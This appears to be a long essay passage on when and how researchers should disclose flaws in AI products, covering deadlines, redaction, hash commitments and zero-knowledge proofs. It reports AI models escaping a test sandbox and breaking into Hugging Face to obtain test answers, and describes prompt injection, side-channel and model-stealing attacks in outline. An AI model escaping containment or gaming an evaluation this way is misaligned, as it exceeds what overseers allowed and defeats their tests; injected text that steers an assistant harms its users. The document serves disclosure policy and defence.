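Accounts differ on how complete the fixes were by then. In the final paper, Weiss and colleagues write that the vendors acknowledged the flaw and patched it within the first month, except for Perplexity, WriteSonic, CKSource and Anthropic, which didn't answer repeated messages over six weeks. They write that they went public only after confirming that the vendors' systems were safe. But according to an Ars Technica report from that week, as reposted by Ben-Gurion University, OpenAI and Cloudflare had put their fixes in place within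 the previous 48 hours, and Microsoft was still promising to address the problem in an update. The news report is probably more reliable on this point, because its author was writing at the time and quoted Microsoft directly. In the first version of the paper, the researchers also described themselves as still in dialogue with the vendors.

So the March publication came after a fix for some users and before one for others. The DEF CON talk, which the television and video database TheTVDB (2024) dates to 11 August, fits the rule better. It came 192 days after the first reports, and everything in it had been public for five months. It still didn't fully meet the rule. In their abstract, reprinted by tl;dr sec, the speakers offered to teach the audience how to find the same flaw in other assistants, and days later they presented a paper that still listed four vendors as never having replied.

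When a flaw affects a dozen vendors, "after a fix" could mean after the first vendor fixes it, after the largest ones do, or after all of them do. If the speaker waits for all of them, the least responsive vendor sets the date. If she doesn't, some users will still be exposed when she speaks. The Ben-Gurion group in effect waited for the large vendors that answered, which seems reasonable because those vendors served most of the people at risk.

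Several vendors asked the researchers how to fix the flaw, and the researchers tested whether the defences worked. In this respect the group did better than anyone in the Gemini case, because users didn't have to rely only on the vendors' word.

The case also shows how hard it is to measure the harm from waiting to disclose. Cloudflare reported that it had seen no malicious use of the flaw, but this is weak evidence that there was none. The attacker only listens to traffic, and Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Ars Technica that this can happen without the vendor or its customer knowing.

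### When the vendor is the speaker

On 5 August 2026, two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, told a Black Hat audience how the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet, but the models got out and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

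To get out, the models exploited a zero-day flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that stores and supplies software packages. OpenAI followed the rule fairly closely in handling the flaw. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) referred only to third-party software and said it was working with the vendor on a patch. It named Artifactory a week later, on 28 July. By the next day, JFrog had confirmed that it had fixed the flaw, according to Fortune (2026). The talk followed a week after that.

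JFrog had fixed the main flaw before the talk, but it is unclear whether the other flaws had been fixed. During its review, OpenAI found further vulnerabilities in Artifactory and reported them to JFrog, but it did not say whether JFrog had fixed them. The models had also used zero-day flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI did not say whether those flaws remained open.

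Artifactory also shows that a fix can exist before it is deployed. OpenAI ran the product on its own systems, as other customers may do, and each of them has to install the new version. JFrog could not update all those copies at once, so a week between the fix and the talk may have been too short for some customers. Waiting seems a small burden when a fix reaches everyone quickly, as it does with a hosted model, but the ordinary software around the model can't always be fixed that way.

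The speakers went into some depth. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they dated the models' first use of the Artifactory flaw to 26 May, eight weeks before OpenAI's first statement. In *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas* (2026), Whittaker found the talk technical but understandable. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Willison called it a last-minute presentation and noted that the video came out a day later, whereas Black Hat's 2025 recordings took about seven months to reach the public, by Semgrep's count.

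Unlike an outside researcher, OpenAI had no vendor to wait for, because the models were its own, and it could choose when to speak and how much to say. OpenAI deserves credit for giving such a detailed account of an embarrassing failure within three weeks of admitting to it. But the audience heard its version first. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had brought in to assess the models' behaviour independently, did not publish until later that month. A vendor speaking about its own failure can therefore follow every rule on fixes and still decide which facts people hear first.

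### Whether the public ever hears

If nobody may speak until the vendor has fixed the flaw, a vendor can prevent a talk by never fixing it or by deciding that there is nothing to fix. According to SC Media, when Zenity reported an attack on the coding tool Cursor in 2025, Cursor's makers replied that it was a known issue and advised changing the settings. For an open-weight model, a complete fix may never come. A researcher who has signed an agreement like Anthropic's for jailbreaks remains bound by it even after a fix.

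People who favour waiting reply that most coordinated cases do end in publication. This may be true, but there don't seem to be any public figures to support it. Vendors and bounty platforms could provide some, since they know how many reports they receive and how many become public. Outsiders see only published cases, so a list of well-known examples would make the record look good even if vendors had suppressed most of the others.

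The published cases also support the rule less than they seem to. Four of the 12 vendors in the 2024 side-channel paper had not replied when the researchers went public. If the researchers had waited for a fix from every vendor, they could not have published in March, and perhaps not in August either.

Microsoft faced the same choice in 2025, this time as the finder. Its researchers discovered a related side channel in AI chat services, and their *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes the work as building on the Ben-Gurion research. They told the providers in June and published in early November, according to Live Science's *Popular AI chatbots have an alarming encryption flaw*. Microsoft published even though only some providers, including OpenAI and Microsoft itself, had fixed the problem and others had declined to.

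The cases do support the narrower claim that vendors who engage with a researcher usually let her speak in the end. Google thanked the people who had attacked Gemini, and the Ben-Gurion group reports no objection from any vendor that replied. But Google had asked for a fixed number of days, and both side-channel teams published while some vendors still had no fix. None of these researchers gave every vendor unlimited time.

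## The case for speaking on a deadline, fixed or not

Researchers who publish on a deadline choose in advance how long they will wait and tell the vendor in the first message. If the researcher who broke the email assistant gives its vendor 90 days, the vendor knows from the start when she will speak, and she doesn't have to judge three months later whether the vendor is trying hard enough to deserve more time.

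### How the clock runs

The clock starts with the report to the vendor. When the researcher found the flaw makes no difference, and neither does the conference's timetable.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, has one of the oldest deadlines. In October 2000, it announced that it would publish every flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch or workaround existed (CERT/CC, 2000). CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has this rule. CERT/CC may choose another date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the fix requires changing an established standard. It tells vendors its plans and negotiates with them when necessary. In its guidance on timing, CERT/CC also accepts early publication when a vendor doesn't respond,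 acts in bad faith or denies that the flaw exists.

The 90-day deadline is best known from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-day flaws in Google's products and other companies'. Willis (2021) explained a change, in effect until November 2026, that gave users 30 days to install a patch before Project Zero published the details, as long as the vendor had fixed the flaw in time. Under this *90+30 policy*, if a vendor shipped a patch on day 47, Project Zero would publish the details on day 77. A vendor that missed day 90 but promised a patch within the next 14 days could ask for a grace period.

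On 13 November 2026, Project Zero abolished both the extra 30 days and the grace period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. It now publishes on day 90 whether or not a fix exists, and it will shorten the deadline twice because it believes AI tools have made 90 days too long. It also changed the policy because the parts that needed a vendor's agreement, such as deciding whether a bug was fixed, were "quickly becoming unmanageable", as Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero put it in Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Project Zero will still tell the public whether a fix exists. A similar rule would avoid a lot of argument over AI flaws, because a vendor and a researcher can easily disagree about whether a new filter is a fix.

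| Policy | Days from report to publication | Extra time | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, since 2000 | 45 | By negotiation | CERT/CC may change the date |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90, or 30 days after a timely fix | 14-day grace period | 7 days |
| Project Zero, since November 2026 | 90, then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | None, except rarely for hardware | 7 days, under Google's general policy |
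| Anthropic, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 14 days if the vendor is making progress | 7 days, with 7 more on request |

Anthropic previously used a 90-day deadline. Under its new policy, it will usually wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a vendor ignores a report for 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the flaw to an outside coordinator and then publish when the original deadline expires.

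Shorter deadlines also suit speakers. For the researcher who waited for Black Hat Europe's decision and reported her flaw on 25 September 2026, a 90-day deadline would expire after the talk, but a 60-day deadline would expire on 24 November, 15 days before it. A vendor could reasonably suspect that she had chosen 60 days to fit the conference. CERT/CC recommends that researchers and vendors declare their policies openly, and a researcher who had declared hers before finding the flaw could easily answer that suspicion.

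### Announcing that a report exists

In July 2025, Project Zero added a step at the start of its disclosure process (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team says publicly which vendor it told, which product is affected, when it filed the report and when the deadline expires. It holds back the technical details and any proof of concept. Project Zero calls this a trial, and it was still updating its public list of reports in November 2026.

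Willis wanted to help companies that build products from other companies' parts. When a chip maker fixes its driver, a phone's owner gains nothing until the phone's manufacturer adds the new driver to an update. If the manufacturer knows a report exists, it can ask the chip maker about it. Many AI products have similar layers. The company that sells the email assistant may rent the model from another company, and it may not hear that a researcher has reported a flaw in it.

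Willis accepted that the notices might bring unwelcome attention to vendors that have no such customers and must fix the flaw alone, but he thought having one consistent rule justified this. The notices contain very little that would help attackers. An entry may reveal only that Project Zero reported a flaw in Apple's image codecs, the code that opens picture files, whereas a conference abstract usually reveals much more.

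### Why a date might make vendors act

A vendor usually has more reports than its engineers can handle, and an undisclosed flaw does it no harm until someone exploits it. Once the vendor has a publication date, it can expect customers to ask questions that day if it has done nothing about the flaw.

Project Zero's researchers say they learned this from over a decade of letting vendors choose the date (Google Project Zero, 2019). Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The researchers objected to the delay because they had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws. Researchers now find the same flaws more often. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company receives 15 times as many duplicate bounty reports as it did in 2023. Some of that growth must come from a larger total number of reports, and the people who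 file them are not attackers, but if two honest researchers can find the same flaw, an attacker probably can too.

Speaking on a deadline would help users even if deadlines never hurried a vendor. People who rely on an unfixed product have an interest in knowing that it is unsafe. As with Gemini, some of them can protect themselves without waiting for the vendor. An employer who learned about the email flaw could require staff to approve every message the assistant sends.

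Publication also tells attackers about the flaw. Project Zero argues that releasing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to what attackers can do. Its reports usually cover one of several flaws an attacker would need to combine, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another way in. This is plausible for phones and browsers, but it doesn't carry over well to AI assistants. A complete prompt injection attack may be a paragraph of text that someone with no skill can copy. A speaker who relied on Project Zero's reasoning would therefore have to withhold the text or accept that she was giving some of the audience an attack they couldn't have built.

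When Project Zero consulted vendors before its latest change, they also warned that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the bugs it reported ahead of more serious ones, and that vendors who couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero had already conceded that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. It proposed that more researchers set deadlines, so that vendors would have to rank flaws by seriousness again. But if every report had a 30-day deadline, the dates would no longer help a vendor decide what to fix first.

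Ian McKellar raised a different objection in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). He argued that Google benefits when Project Zero reduces confidence in its competitors' products, so the team's credibility depends on treating Google the same way. It seems to be doing so. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero listed six flaws that had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five were in Google's own Pixel phones or Android, and the oldest two had been open for 231 days. But disclosure hasn't always made Google fix its flaws quickly.

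### The people who would not wait

Under full disclosure, researchers publish everything at once. Schneier defended the practice in a 2007 essay, calling it "a damned good idea" and public scrutiny "the only reliable way to improve security". He argued that software flaws mostly hurt users, so a sensible vendor treats them as a public-relations problem, and users who want them fixed have to make that problem worse.

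Schneier supported this with some history. Companies used to ignore researchers who reported flaws privately, or threaten to sue them. When researchers began announcing flaws without the details, companies called the flaws theoretical. By his account, companies started fixing things only after researchers published the full details. Google also called the Gemini attacks theoretical in 2025, but by then it had built defences against them.

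Deadline disclosure gets its force from the full-disclosure tradition, because the researcher threatens full disclosure and gives notice. CERT/CC announced its 45-day rule on Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted the details of flaws.

Schneier's point about incentives applies to AI companies as much as to other vendors. Still, the argument for giving no notice seems weak for a hosted model, since the vendor may be able to protect every user within days. A researcher who publishes immediately also gives up her bargaining power, because the vendor has nothing left to fear from her. Waiting for a patch achieves less for an open-weight model, but a few days' notice would still let the developer prepare a warning.

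### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, tested the deadline approach on AI products by publishing flaws in them almost daily for a month. He said in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) that he had first reported flaws to the vendor of every coding assistant he reviewed. These assistants write and run software for developers, so a successful prompt injection can let a stranger steal passwords or take over the developer's computer.

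Of the 29 posts listed in Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up*, 27 covered individual products, one covered a type of product, and one demonstrated a research virus that spreads through AI assistants. Windsurf had four posts, and Amp Code, Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer had three each. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft's GitHub and Cursor also appeared.

In his announcement, Rehberger wrote that many vendors fixed their flaws quickly, some within days, but others ignored his reports for months and a few stopped replying. He added that some vendors seemed unsure how to deal with prompt injection, yet kept adding risky features. On the project's website, Embrace the Red's *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), he gave the unresponsive vendors as a reason for the project and said he wanted to encourage accountability and timely action.

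He gave no tally of fixed and unfixed flaws in the announcement or the closing list, so it is hard to say what share were fixed. He marked all three Amp Code flaws as fixed in the titles of his posts. The flaws in Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor received CVE identifiers, which usually means that the vendor has acknowledged the problem. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, reviewed the first 15 posts in the middle of the month in *The Summer of Johann* (2025), published on his weblog. He found that some vendors had fixed their flaws, but that in "an alarming number of cases" they had not done so after 90 or 120 days.

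Willison noticed that vendors had mostly left a flaw alone when closing it would have made the tool much less useful. Deadlines may work badly in such cases, because a vendor whose product depends on letting an assistant read strangers' text and run commands has no simple fix to rush out before publication, as it could for a simple bug it had neglected. But the duty to inform users becomes stronger. If the vendor is never going to fix the flaw, publication is the only way for customers to learn about it.

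When a vendor said it would not fix a flaw, Project Zero published the details at once, with its own assessment of the vendor's reasons, and treated the report as an ordinary bug that anyone could discuss. Project Zero says vendors assessed its reports much more carefully as a result. The same rule would fit AI flaws well, since vendors sometimes answer that a prompt injection is a known issue, as Cursor's makers told Zenity in 2025.

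Rehberger also presented the work at conferences. He spoke in Taiwan and Bangkok in August 2025, promising to demonstrate some different techniques at each, and later in Portugal, San Francisco and on Vancouver Island. In December, he showed complete attacks on assistants including Claude Code, Copilot, Jules and Devin in *Agentic ProbLLMs*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress. That gave a vendor that had missed its deadline before August at least four more months to act. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the conference paper published in February, describes vendor responses ranging from rapid fixes to none at all.

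A year later, researchers at Black Hat 2026 presented attacks on the coding assistants of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all three companies released mitigations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026). Anthropic issued several patches. Google changed which environments its tool trusts, and OpenAI tightened its own workflows and told developers to treat one type of instruction file as untrusted. These responses may not be due to the earlier publicity, since these three vendors also have the most staff to spare. The smaller companies on Rehberger's list would be a better test of whether publicity works.

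### Whether publicity speeds up fixes

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) estimated the effect of disclosure for ordinary software, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that ran a public database of flaws. It found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. For example, if an unpatched flaw had a 1% chance of being patched each day, the average wait would be 100 days. At 2.5% a day, it would be 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source vendors.

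This study is the best evidence that publicity makes vendors act, because it covers many vendors and compares flaws before and after disclosure. But nobody chose at random which flaws to disclose. Disclosure would look more effective than it was if finders tended to publish when they knew a patch was close, and less effective if they published mostly when vendors were stalling. The data also predate AI assistants and describe vendors that knew how to write a patch. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about vendors that can fix a flaw but haven't than about vendors that don't know how to stop prompt injection.

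Project Zero has more recent figures, though only for its own reports. By July 2025, it had reported 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline and had published 95 without a patch, so it says vendors fixed 95.5% "under deadline". That figure includes fixes made in the 14-day grace period, which began in February 2015. Between then and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws (84.5%) within 90 days, fixed another 238 in the grace period, and left 60 unfixed.

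Fixes made during the grace period are some evidence that vendors work to the deadline. On day 90, vendors still had 298 flaws to fix, and they fixed 80% of them in the next 14 days. At their average pace from the first 90 days, they would have fixed about 25%. Some of the difference may come from monthly updates that happened to be due then, but it is large enough that the deadline probably explains part of it.

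These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how fast vendors would have been without a deadline. Project Zero offers two comparisons over time. One vendor became 40% faster at answering the team's reports over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero doesn't name either vendor, and it presumably chose examples that favoured its policy. Vendors may also have met its deadlines by neglecting other researchers' reports, in which case some of the improvement came only from changing which reports they handled first.

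Project Zero's public list for 2026 shows that vendors had closed 57 reports by 3 November, 19 of them within 30 days, 36 within 60 and 54 within 90. Under the 30-day rule planned for 2028, Project Zero would have published 38 of those 57 flaws before the vendor had finished. Vendors may work faster once the rule takes effect, but they would have to speed up considerably to meet it.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, predicted that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, apart from one that took 31. The list supports her point about speed. FreeType, a free library for drawing text, closed four reports in four days or fewer, while Samsung's took between 36 and 94 days. But these quick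 fixes don't rule out the burnout Hutchins was worried about.

A deadline also puts pressure on a vendor only if the vendor believes the researcher will keep to it. In June 2026, the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that ten flaws found by Anthropic were still unpublished after Anthropic's own 90-day deadline, and that 168 more would reach theirs within a month. By November, Anthropic said it was publishing flaws whose disclosure period had closed. It had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may not hear about every patch, so this figure isn't comparable to Project Zero's. It does suggest that finders can now report flaws much faster than maintainers can deal with them, and a deadline alone won't help with that.

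None of these figures covers AI assistants. Project Zero's 2026 list consists of products such as operating systems, graphics drivers and image software. Rehberger's month does cover assistants, but he chose the targets himself and had no comparison group of flaws that stayed private. Fix dates are also harder to establish for hosted products. In Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, one researcher describes reporting a weakness to OpenAI, which fixed it within weeks without making clear what it had changed. Measuring the effect properly would require rerunning each attack regularly from the day it was reported and recording when it stopped working.

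From December 2026, Google will automatically release bounty reports that earned $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Researchers will be able to study more of the flaws Google fixed, but the released reports won't cover those it left unfixed.

### Somewhere to send the report

Deadlines depend on the vendor having somebody who reads reports, and on the researcher being able to test the product without losing her account or being sued. Outside testers of AI have often had neither. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others published an open letter, signed by hundreds of people, asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety research from account suspensions and legal threats.

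*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025), written by specialists in security, machine learning, law and policy, went further with three proposals for general-purpose AI systems. First, researchers should report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that companies can reproduce and rank the reports. Second, companies should run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and promise legal protection to the people who report them. Third, somebody should build a system for passing each report to every company it affects, because a flaw in one model often affects others.

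The second proposal has made the most visible progress. Anthropic was already running a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024, before the paper appeared. OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, a year after the paper, but it is unclear whether the proposal influenced that decision. The standard form would also help Black Hat's reviewers, who learn very little about how reliably an AI attack works. The third proposal would have spared the Ben-Gurion team from contacting 12 vendors one at a time.

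Better channels would also make deadlines fairer. A vendor with no address for reports can say, sometimes truthfully, that it never heard from the researcher before her talk. But the proposals give researchers no leverage over a vendor that reads the report and does nothing. Rehberger reached most of the companies he wrote to, and some of them still left their customers exposed after 120 days.

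## The case for leaving details out, and how it is done

If a vendor misses the deadline, the researcher can still give her talk and leave out the details needed to repeat the attack. People who favour redaction argue that users and attackers need different information. Users of the email assistant need to know that a stranger's message can make it send out their files, and how to limit the damage, for instance by approving every outgoing message. They can do that without seeing the text of the stranger's message, which an attacker would need.

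*Cheesecloth* (2023), a paper on proving that a software flaw exists without revealing it, treats the choice between telling the public and telling only the vendor as a dilemma. A redacted talk is a compromise that puts some public pressure on the vendor without revealing the attack. But the pressure may be weak if vendors dismiss flaws announced without details, as Schneier says they once did.

Redaction also hinders defenders. A company that built its own email assistant on an open-weight model would learn from a redacted talk that such assistants can leak files, but it couldn't run the attack to see whether its own assistant is vulnerable. The speaker can offer the details privately to security teams that ask, but then she has to decide which requests are genuine.

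### What each method hides

Leaving out the vendor's name works only if many products fit the rest of the description, and HiddenLayer's description of home cameras probably fit too few. Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a flaw that the company's model had found in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' programs apart on a shared cloud server. They said that the product was in real use and written in a language designed to prevent memory errors, and that a hostile customer could write to the host machine's memory. Few products fit all of that. Anthropic's public list of flaws now includes one in Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor, that sounds similar and may be the same.

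Removing the product's name keeps its users from learning that they are at risk, and may needlessly worry users of every similar product. A speaker who wants to warn people should probably remove other details before the name.

Speakers can leave out the payload, which for a prompt injection is the hidden message itself, so that unskilled people can't copy it. They usually still explain where the message goes and what the assistant does with it. Skilled listeners could start writing their own version from that, so it is debatable how much the omission slows them down. Speakers can safely share some facts about the payload, such as how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, and the audience learns more about the danger from these than from the wording.

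A recorded demonstration lets the speaker check every frame before anyone else sees it. She should cover any text she wants to hide with a solid block, because people have sometimes recovered words from blurred images. The screen layout may still identify the product, and the size of the block shows roughly how long the text is. A recording could also show the only success in fifty tries, so she should tell the audience how many tries it took.

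A vague abstract keeps the mechanism out of the public programme until the day of the talk. Organisers publish schedules well before speakers finish their slides, as Semgrep points out, and an attacker or a vendor could search them for talks about a particular product. The speaker's name and earlier work are still public, though, and may point to the target. A vague abstract won't look suspicious, because most talk titles are puns, according to Semgrep.

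Speakers can also release the slides or a tool after the talk, which may give the vendor all the time it needs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes the industry's recommended practice as waiting 30 days after a timely patch to publish the full technical details. Delaying a tool probably achieves more than delaying slides, because the audience can photograph a slide but can't rebuild a program after seeing it briefly.

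### A number withheld at OpenAI's request

Researchers sometimes publish the whole method and withhold a result. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that anyone with ordinary paid access to some commercial models could work out their width, which their makers kept secret. Width is the number of internal values from which a model calculates each next word. Wider models are often larger overall, so competitors might like to know it.

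The method uses simple algebra. For each next word, a model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 tokens. The scores are **W** times **x**, where **x** is a much shorter list of internal values and **W** is the model's final table of weights. The length of **x** is the model's width, *h*. The scores from different queries can therefore vary in at most *h* independent ways, however many queries someone sends. The researchers collected scores for random queries until new ones stopped adding anything independent, and the number of independent sets gave them *h*. The companies' services didn't return the full scores, but the researchers could reconstruct them from settings the services offered.

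With OpenAI's permission, the group tried this on five of its models. They published the widths of three older ones (1,024, 2,048 and 1,536) because OpenAI had retired them and the numbers could no longer do harm. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they printed an asterisk instead and explained that OpenAI had asked them not to publish the number. They also chose not to extract the final table of weights from the gpt-3.5 models, although they estimated it would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. They deleted all the data from the attack on OpenAI's models.

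Readers lost very little because of the asterisk. OpenAI confirmed that the withheld numbers were accurate, and the researchers had tested the method on six open models whose widths anyone can look up. It was exact or off by one on five of them. It gave 757 for the sixth, which has a nominal width of 768, and the researchers found that the model really uses only 757 dimensions. An outsider could repeat these tests without knowing anything about gpt-3.5-turbo.

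The omission mainly protected a trade secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning a model's final layer, so publishing the number would not have put OpenAI's customers at much risk. In return for withholding it, the researchers got permission to test real products and a vendor willing to check their answers. Before publication, OpenAI and Google also changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive. That seems a good arrangement, although OpenAI was closer to the work than most vendors would be, because one of the paper's authors, Eric Wallace, worked there.

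The researchers couldn't be sure the number would stay secret, because another group had found the same flaw at the same time and could have made the same calculation.

### Releasing the 2023 red-team data in stages

In August 2023, AI Village and the non-profits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence invited people at DEF CON to attack language models from eight companies. The organisers' Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages. Many of the successful conversations were in effect instructions for making a model misbehave.

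The organisers planned to release this material over about a year. They first published slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, which listed the challenges, including one to persuade a model playing a company's systems administrator to give participants administrator rights. The slides showed what people had attempted but not the conversations in which they had succeeded. Researchers who wanted to write papers were to get a "scrubbed" version of the data in September 2023, and the organisers promised a report for February 2024 and the full dataset for August 2024. The companies had the data in the meantime. Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots*, an NPR report from the event, reports that they intended to use it to make their systems safer.

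At least part of the data came out ahead of that schedule. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which appeared before that year's DEF CON, quotes a statement in the organisers' report that the dataset was on GitHub. The organisers called the dataset "semi-public", so they may still have restricted some of it. It is unclear whether they released everything in August as planned.

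The dataset included the conversations, which conference speakers usually withhold, but did not label the models' answers by vendor. It therefore left out what users would most want to know, which was whose model failed most often. That suits research into how language models fail in general but is less useful as a warning to the public. The organisers admitted that the missing labels made the results harder to analyse. But labels could also have misled people, because some companies had entered research models with little safety training and others had entered products with extra layers of protection. The companies might also have stayed away if they had expected a public ranking.

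### The room and the internet

A speaker can give the audience in the room a different amount of detail from everyone else. Semgrep estimates that 54% of the programme at the three Las Vegas conferences went unrecorded. The exact figure is doubtful, because Semgrep also counted 603 videos from about 1,120 sessions in 2025, which would leave about 46% without a video. Either way, much of the programme never reached people who weren't there.

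| Event in 2025 | What the organisers recorded | When the public could watch |
|---|---|---|
| BSidesLV | 121 of 124 eligible talks | December, about four months later |
| Black Hat | 101 of 110 Briefings | After about seven months; pass holders earlier |
| DEF CON | About a third of the programme | From a median of 61 days at the fastest village; the other two thirds never |

A speaker in an unrecorded DEF CON village could explain a mechanism aloud and leave it off her slides, so only the people present would hear it. At Black Hat, a vendor that learned of a flaw on the morning of the talk would still have about seven months before the video became public, well beyond a 90-day deadline. A speaker shouldn't count on that delay, because the recording of OpenAI's talk came out after a day. She could ask the organisers when the video will be released, or ask them not to record the talk.

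Even so, the room is not private. A DEF CON pass cost $520 to $600 in 2026 and a Black Hat pass $2,495 to $3,399, which a serious criminal or a government could easily afford. Reporters attend too. While the organisers of the 2023 event were still planning how to release their data, a student told an NPR reporter how he had got a chatbot to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. Michigan Public published his one-sentence explanation.

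### Committing to a report without publishing it

A speaker who leaves out the details can prove later that she had them on the day of the talk. She can do this with a hash function, a public calculation that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make a second file that produces the same string.

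1. The researcher writes a full report, including everything she plans to leave out, and saves it as a file.
2. She runs the file through the hash function and gets the string.
3. She shows the string on a slide or posts it online on the day of the talk.
4. Once the vendor has fixed the flaw, she publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the same function on the file. If the result matches the string on the slide, she has not altered the report since the talk.

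The report needs enough detail that nobody can guess its contents. If it contained only a vendor's name, an attacker could hash the names of fifty AI companies and see which one matched the published hash. Adding a long random number to the report prevents this.

Anthropic used the technique in April 2026 for flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Over 99% of them had no patch yet, so Carlini, Cheng and colleagues described many of them only in general terms. They acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify, and published hashes for the flaws and exploits they had mentioned, including the one in the virtual machine monitor. Other hashes covered web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. The researchers promised to replace each hash with the document behind it once disclosure was complete, at most 135 days after reporting the flaw.

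Anthropic has since made this routine. By 2 November 2026, it had listed 7,349 hashes in a public ledger, one for each finding it had reported or planned to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains what outsiders can see at each stage.

| Stage | What anyone can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers | The hash and the date of the commitment |
| After it sends them the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
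| After the disclosure period ends | Also the project, the type of bug and an identifier; usually the report and the file for checking the hash |
| If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it | The hash and the date, marked as withdrawn |

The file behind each hash has a fixed layout, because a single extra space would change the hash. It includes the description, the technical details and the steps to reproduce the flaw, but only a hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic can therefore publish the report without the attack code, and if the code comes out later, people can check it against the report. A conference speaker could do the same with a payload.

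The ledger also makes it harder to cheat by committing to a hundred guesses about where flaws lie and later revealing only the correct ones. Anthropic never removes a hash, so outsiders can at least count the withdrawn ones, although they may not learn why it withdrew a finding it had not yet revealed. The ledger's dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records, and a date can be earlier than the day the company calculated the hash or first listed it. A hash shown on a conference slide to several hundred people is easier to date.

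### Proving a flaw without revealing it

A commitment shows that a file existed, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that its owner's claim is true. The proof convinces other people that someone knows a secret with a certain property, without revealing it. In an example from Trail of Bits, a program adds two private numbers, and the proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. For a software flaw, the secret is the input that triggers it. As an official from DARPA, the US defence research agency, explained to SC Media, someone writes a program that outputs one if an input breaks the software and zero otherwise. The researcher then proves that she knows an input for which the output is one. The proof software turns each step of the program into an equation linking the computer's state before and after that step, and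 shows that every equation holds.

Most early uses of zero-knowledge proofs to disclose vulnerabilities were demonstrations. According to DARPA (2021), Trail of Bits proved that it could open a smart lock without revealing how. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023) found it practical to prove knowledge of real exploits for software running on real processors, even without the software's source code.

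In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support a result that it considered dangerous. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the physical hardware previously thought necessary. They kept secret the circuits (the sequences of operations that would break the cryptography). Google's proof covered a program that ran a circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and confirmed that the circuit stayed under a stated size. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the circuit.

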